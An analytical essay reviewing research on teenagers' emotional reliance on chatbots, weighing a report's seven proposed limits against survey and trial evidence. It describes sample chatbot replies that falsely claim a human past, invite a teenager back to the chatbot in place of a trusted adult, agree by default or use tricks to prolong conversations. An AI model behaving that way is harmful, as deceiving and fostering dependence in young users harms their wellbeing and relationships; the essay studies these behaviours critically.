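Teenagers can use a chatbot like an AI companion even if it isn't sold as one. In *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 for the country's online safety regulator. Only 8% had ever used an app marketed as a companion, but half of those who had used ordinary assistants like ChatGPT had used them for something personal or social, such as talking about their feelings or asking what to do in a situation.

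### The argument about friction

Teenagers gradually turn from their parents towards their peers and become more sensitive to what those peers think. Their responses to reward also mature earlier than their impulse control. Other teenagers tend to be blunt, and when a friend says "I hate when you do that," a teenager learns to stop. The report explains this learning as prediction error. For example, someone who makes a joke expecting a laugh but gets an awkward silence revises their idea of what is funny or who will find it funny.

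An always agreeable chatbot offers few of these surprises. It is available at any hour and rarely takes offence, and a company that measures success by how long people use it has little reason to make it more demanding. Cerioli worries that this comfort could replace some of the disagreement and rejection from which teenagers learn.

Developmental research offers decent support for the claim that teenagers learn from social feedback. The claim about chatbots also requires that they reduce a teenager's contact with other people or change how the teenager behaves with them. The report cites no study that shows either effect in adolescents. A girl who complains to a chatbot about her friend at night still has to see that friend at school in the morning. She might arrive with a well-rehearsed apology, or more convinced that she was right. Cerioli told Pixel Parenting that much depends on the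 question. A teenager who asks why a friend did something may get several possible reasons, while one who says the friend is no good may just get agreement.

Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes a similar argument by the psychologist Thao Ha, who calls teenagers' moments of social connection "little building blocks" for later relationships. Ha contributed to Cerioli's report and was one of its 17 experts, so her argument is not really independent of it.

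If the danger lies in what a chatbot replaces, parents and regulators can learn fairly little from the product's label, because a teenager can privately confide in a homework assistant. In the interview, Cerioli used the comparison of choosing whom to call after a bad day at work. Most people would call a friend before their banker because of how each has responded to them in the past. Teenagers likewise learn what sort of relationship to expect from a chatbot through its manner.

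### The jealous best friend

In the Lab's main example, a teenager has fought with her best friend, who gets jealous when she talks to other people. Participants wrote two replies. Both suggest talking when everyone is calm, offer the same script for explaining the problem, and recommend setting a boundary if the jealousy continues.

The plainer reply contains little else. In the more intense one, the chatbot opens with sympathy and falsely says that it "went through jealousy in friendships at your age." It tells the teenager that it is there with her, then asks her to report what the friend says next so that they can plan her answer together. Participants consistently judged this version riskier, even though they considered the advice sound.

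Only the plainer reply ends by suggesting a trusted adult. The other invites the teenager to come back to the chatbot instead. Cerioli says that both replies direct her to trusted support if she needs it, and presents the exercise as the same advice with a different emotional pull, but this is a difference in the advice itself, and possibly the most important one. The example also changes several things at once, so it can't show whether the sympathy, the invented past or the invitation worried people most. It still illustrates the idea well, since a filter that checks only for harmful content would probably pass both replies.

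Participants sorted such features into three draft dimensions. Anthropomorphic cues suggested that the chatbot had an inner life or a body, as when it says it is sad. Relational cues presented it as part of the teenager's social world, for instance as a loyal friend with a shared history. Feedback dynamics covered how it handled agreement, praise and judgment.

The third dimension turned out to be too broad. A kind tone, agreement with a bad idea, flattery, and a question that helps someone think are quite different things, and people can't rate them reliably under one heading. After the Lab, the research team replaced the draft with three families of cues:

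- Anthropomorphic cues are signals that the system is a person.
- Interactional cues concern how it conducts the conversation from moment to moment.
- Relational cues are explicit claims about its relationship with the user.

Each cue runs from low to high intensity instead of being simply safe or unsafe.

### Seven limits and several open questions

The Lab produced seven limits for chatbots that talk with people under 18:

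1. They should not be sexual or romantic, even in roleplay.
2. They should not encourage emotional over-reliance or claim an exclusive bond, as in "only I understand you."
3. They should not leave any doubt that they are not human.
4. They should not agree with everything by default.
5. They should respond cautiously when they know little about the situation.
6. They should handle self-harm and similar subjects in a structured way that leads to human help.
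7. They should not use tricks to keep a teenager talking, such as discouraging them from leaving.

A tester could check the first limit in an afternoon. The fourth is much harder to check, because someone has to decide how much agreement is too much, and a chatbot should still tell teenagers when they are right. The seven limits are therefore at very different stages of readiness, although the report calls them all non-negotiable.

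Participants did not settle how much warmth is acceptable. A warm reply may help a frightened teenager ask an adult for help, or it may make the adult seem unnecessary. They also left open whether a chatbot may say "I want to help", which implies an intention, and whether a fictional character may claim to feel cold. They did not decide whether the rules should cover general-purpose chatbots or only products aimed at teenagers. Rules limited to those products would miss most of the use that Herbert and colleagues found. The report also does not answer the companies' question about limiting the length of conversations, though it suggests that such limits would matter less if chatbots exerted less emotional pull.

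### Kim's transcripts and Kirk's month of conversations

Neugnot-Cerioli says the workshop results are structured expert judgment and do not prove any long-term effect. The participants played imaginary chatbots, so their replies may be more or less intense than those of real products. Her main outside evidence is two experiments that she says "independently support" the report's premises.

For *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two short written conversations to 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each. Both conversations were about a student whose group had ignored their ideas. The chatbot in one said that it cared and would always be there, while the chatbot in the other was kind but impersonal and mentioned that AI has no feelings. Among the 253 adolescents who expressed a usable preference, 67% chose the warmer chatbot, 14% chose the plainer one and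 the rest liked both equally. More than half of the parents also preferred the warmer version for their child. On a five-point scale, the adolescents rated the warmer chatbot higher than the other for seeming human (4.03 against 3.30) and for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83).

Adolescents who preferred the warmer chatbot had more anxiety and poorer family relationships than those who preferred the plainer one. The gap in family relationships was about half a standard deviation. But only about 35 adolescents preferred the plainer chatbot, so this comparison is tentative. The sample may also be unusual, since about 58% of these adolescents had used a companion app, compared with 8% in the Australian survey.

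Adolescents gave the warmer chatbot an average helpfulness rating of 4.29 and the plainer one 3.88. Kim and colleagues conclude that they found both styles similarly helpful, which would support Cerioli's view that chatbots can keep the good advice and lose the emotional pull. But the gap is larger than the one for trust, which the researchers did count as a real difference. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant in their adjusted test, though it would be clearly significant in a simple paired comparison of the two averages. Teenagers may well find a plainer chatbot somewhat less helpful, and designers should expect some of them to look for a warmer one.

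Pilyoung Kim, a psychology professor at the University of Denver, led the study. Kim also contributed to Cerioli's report, served as one of its experts and spoke at the Lab, so the study is not independent of Cerioli's work in the usual sense. The data are still new evidence, and Kim's team registered its plan in advance. However, the study measured reactions to a page of text, so it cannot show that anyone became reliant on a chatbot.

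*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger test. None of these researchers appears among Cerioli's contributors or experts. They altered an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They made five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

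At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used the relationship-seeking versions reported feeling about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their wish for future AI companionship was higher by a similar amount. They found the chatbot less engaging over time but still wanted it, which resembles an early stage of dependence.

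Their emotional health did not change, however. The estimated difference between the warmer and colder versions was zero, and the margin of error ruled out anything larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. The researchers also found no clear effect on loneliness or social connection. This is good evidence that a month of short daily chats with a warm chatbot neither helps nor harms the average adult. It is much weaker evidence about lonely teenagers who talk to one for hours every night.

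In summarizing this study, Cerioli mentions the growing attachment but leaves out the finding on wellbeing, the closest thing in her evidence to a direct test of harm. She also says that users came to see the AI as a companion instead of a tool. Relationship-seeking versions moved users about 14 points in that direction, but the average user still considered the AI more of a tool than a friend.

Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell when the chatbot became too eager, which raises a problem for her scale of intensity. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that peak. If teenagers respond similarly, they may become more attached to a pleasant mainstream assistant than to a gushing one, and a rating system that treats the most intense behaviour as the most dangerous would rank the two in the wrong order.

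### How common companionship is, and whether it hurts

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both may be true, and a single survey can't show which.

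About 93% of the respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all the others used an AI companion, roughly four-fifths of companion users would still have such a friendship. So for most companion users, AI has not entirely replaced in-person friendship, though it could still take up time they would have spent with friends.

A European survey also suggests that young people find friends easier to talk to than chatbots. According to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*, 51% of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% for friends, 61% for parents and 37% for psychologists. If chatbots are replacing anyone, it may be professionals, whom many young people would not have contacted anyway.

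That could benefit a teenager with nobody to talk to. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) notes early research suggesting that companions can offer inexpensive emotional support and may relieve loneliness, as well as warnings of dependency in other studies. Cerioli accepts part of this, and her report cites a meta-analysis in which conversational agents showed some potential to reduce depression and distress, though the studies were short and their results varied widely. Of the Australian children who had used assistants or companions, 85% said one had at some point made them feel something good, such as reassured, and 47% said one had made them feel something bad. A fifth had experienced a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction.

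Ambrose (2026) makes the clearest policy objection in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose warns against moral panic and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Cerioli also wants teenagers to have access to AI, so the two disagree mostly about how much evidence policymakers need before they act. She argues that waiting for long-term studies would leave teenagers unprotected during a period of rapid adoption. Her argument is persuasive for romantic roleplay and self-harm, where caution has few downsides, but weaker for ordinary warmth, because a mistaken rule could drive away the teenagers who benefit.

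Some teenagers are themselves uneasy about their attachment to chatbots, according to Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*. The Drexel researchers recommend that chatbots build users' confidence in forming offline relationships, avoid cues that make the software seem human, and offer an easy way to leave. These recommendations resemble several of the Lab's limits.

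### What she tells parents

Cerioli gave an interview to Pixel Parenting three months after the report, and most of what she said fits the evidence. She said there was no blanket answer, and that a chatbot doesn't need to tell a child it missed them. She thought reminders that an answer is only a prediction could be useful now and then, but not in every reply.

She was less careful in a few places. She repeated her usual figure, that half of teenagers use AI for emotional support, but her report says that about half regularly use AI companions and that a smaller, unspecified group does so for social interaction or emotional support. Nearly half of the respondents in the European survey had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, which comes closer to her figure. In Australia, only 22% of users had talked to one about their feelings or challenges.

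She also told parents that relying on AI for advice takes away some of a teenager's agency and confidence. But the report treats this kind of loss as a hypothesis, and much of its evidence comes from adults. She said that adolescents don't flatter each other at all, though they may do so when commenting on each other's selfies.

Cerioli said that two hours of being quizzed on schoolwork is very different from fifteen minutes a day of pouring out feelings to a chatbot. That seems sensible, but parents probably need to consider the hours as well as the purpose. The report cites a trial by Fang and colleagues in which people who spent more time with a chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers also suggested that practical, task-focused use might lead people to hand over too many decisions.

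### The emotional reliance framework

According to the 2026 report, a separate publication, the Emotional Reliance framework, would contain full definitions of each cue, test scenarios and a method for expert scoring. No published version seems to be available. The work has evidently continued, because the Lab used twelve behaviours and iRAISE's later rating tool has fifteen.

Despite its name, the framework would measure chatbots, not teenagers. Experts would read a model's replies and score them for behaviours thought to encourage reliance. The scores would help compare products or check whether an update had made one worse. Goldsmiths' *How do AI chatbots respond to children's emotional vulnerability?* reports that some chatbots act like tools when answering vulnerable children and others more like immersive companions, so there are differences to measure. Researchers at Google DeepMind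 have also shown that ratings of human-like behaviour can match how human an AI seems to users.

A separate study would need to test whether a high score predicts that teenagers will become reliant. Kirk and colleagues have shown how to study reliance in adults, by assigning people to warmer and colder versions of one model and following them for weeks. A trial with teenagers would need stronger safeguards and parental consent, and it should last longer than a month. It could also show whether teenagers' attachment peaks at moderate warmth, which iRAISE would need to know before deciding where high risk begins.
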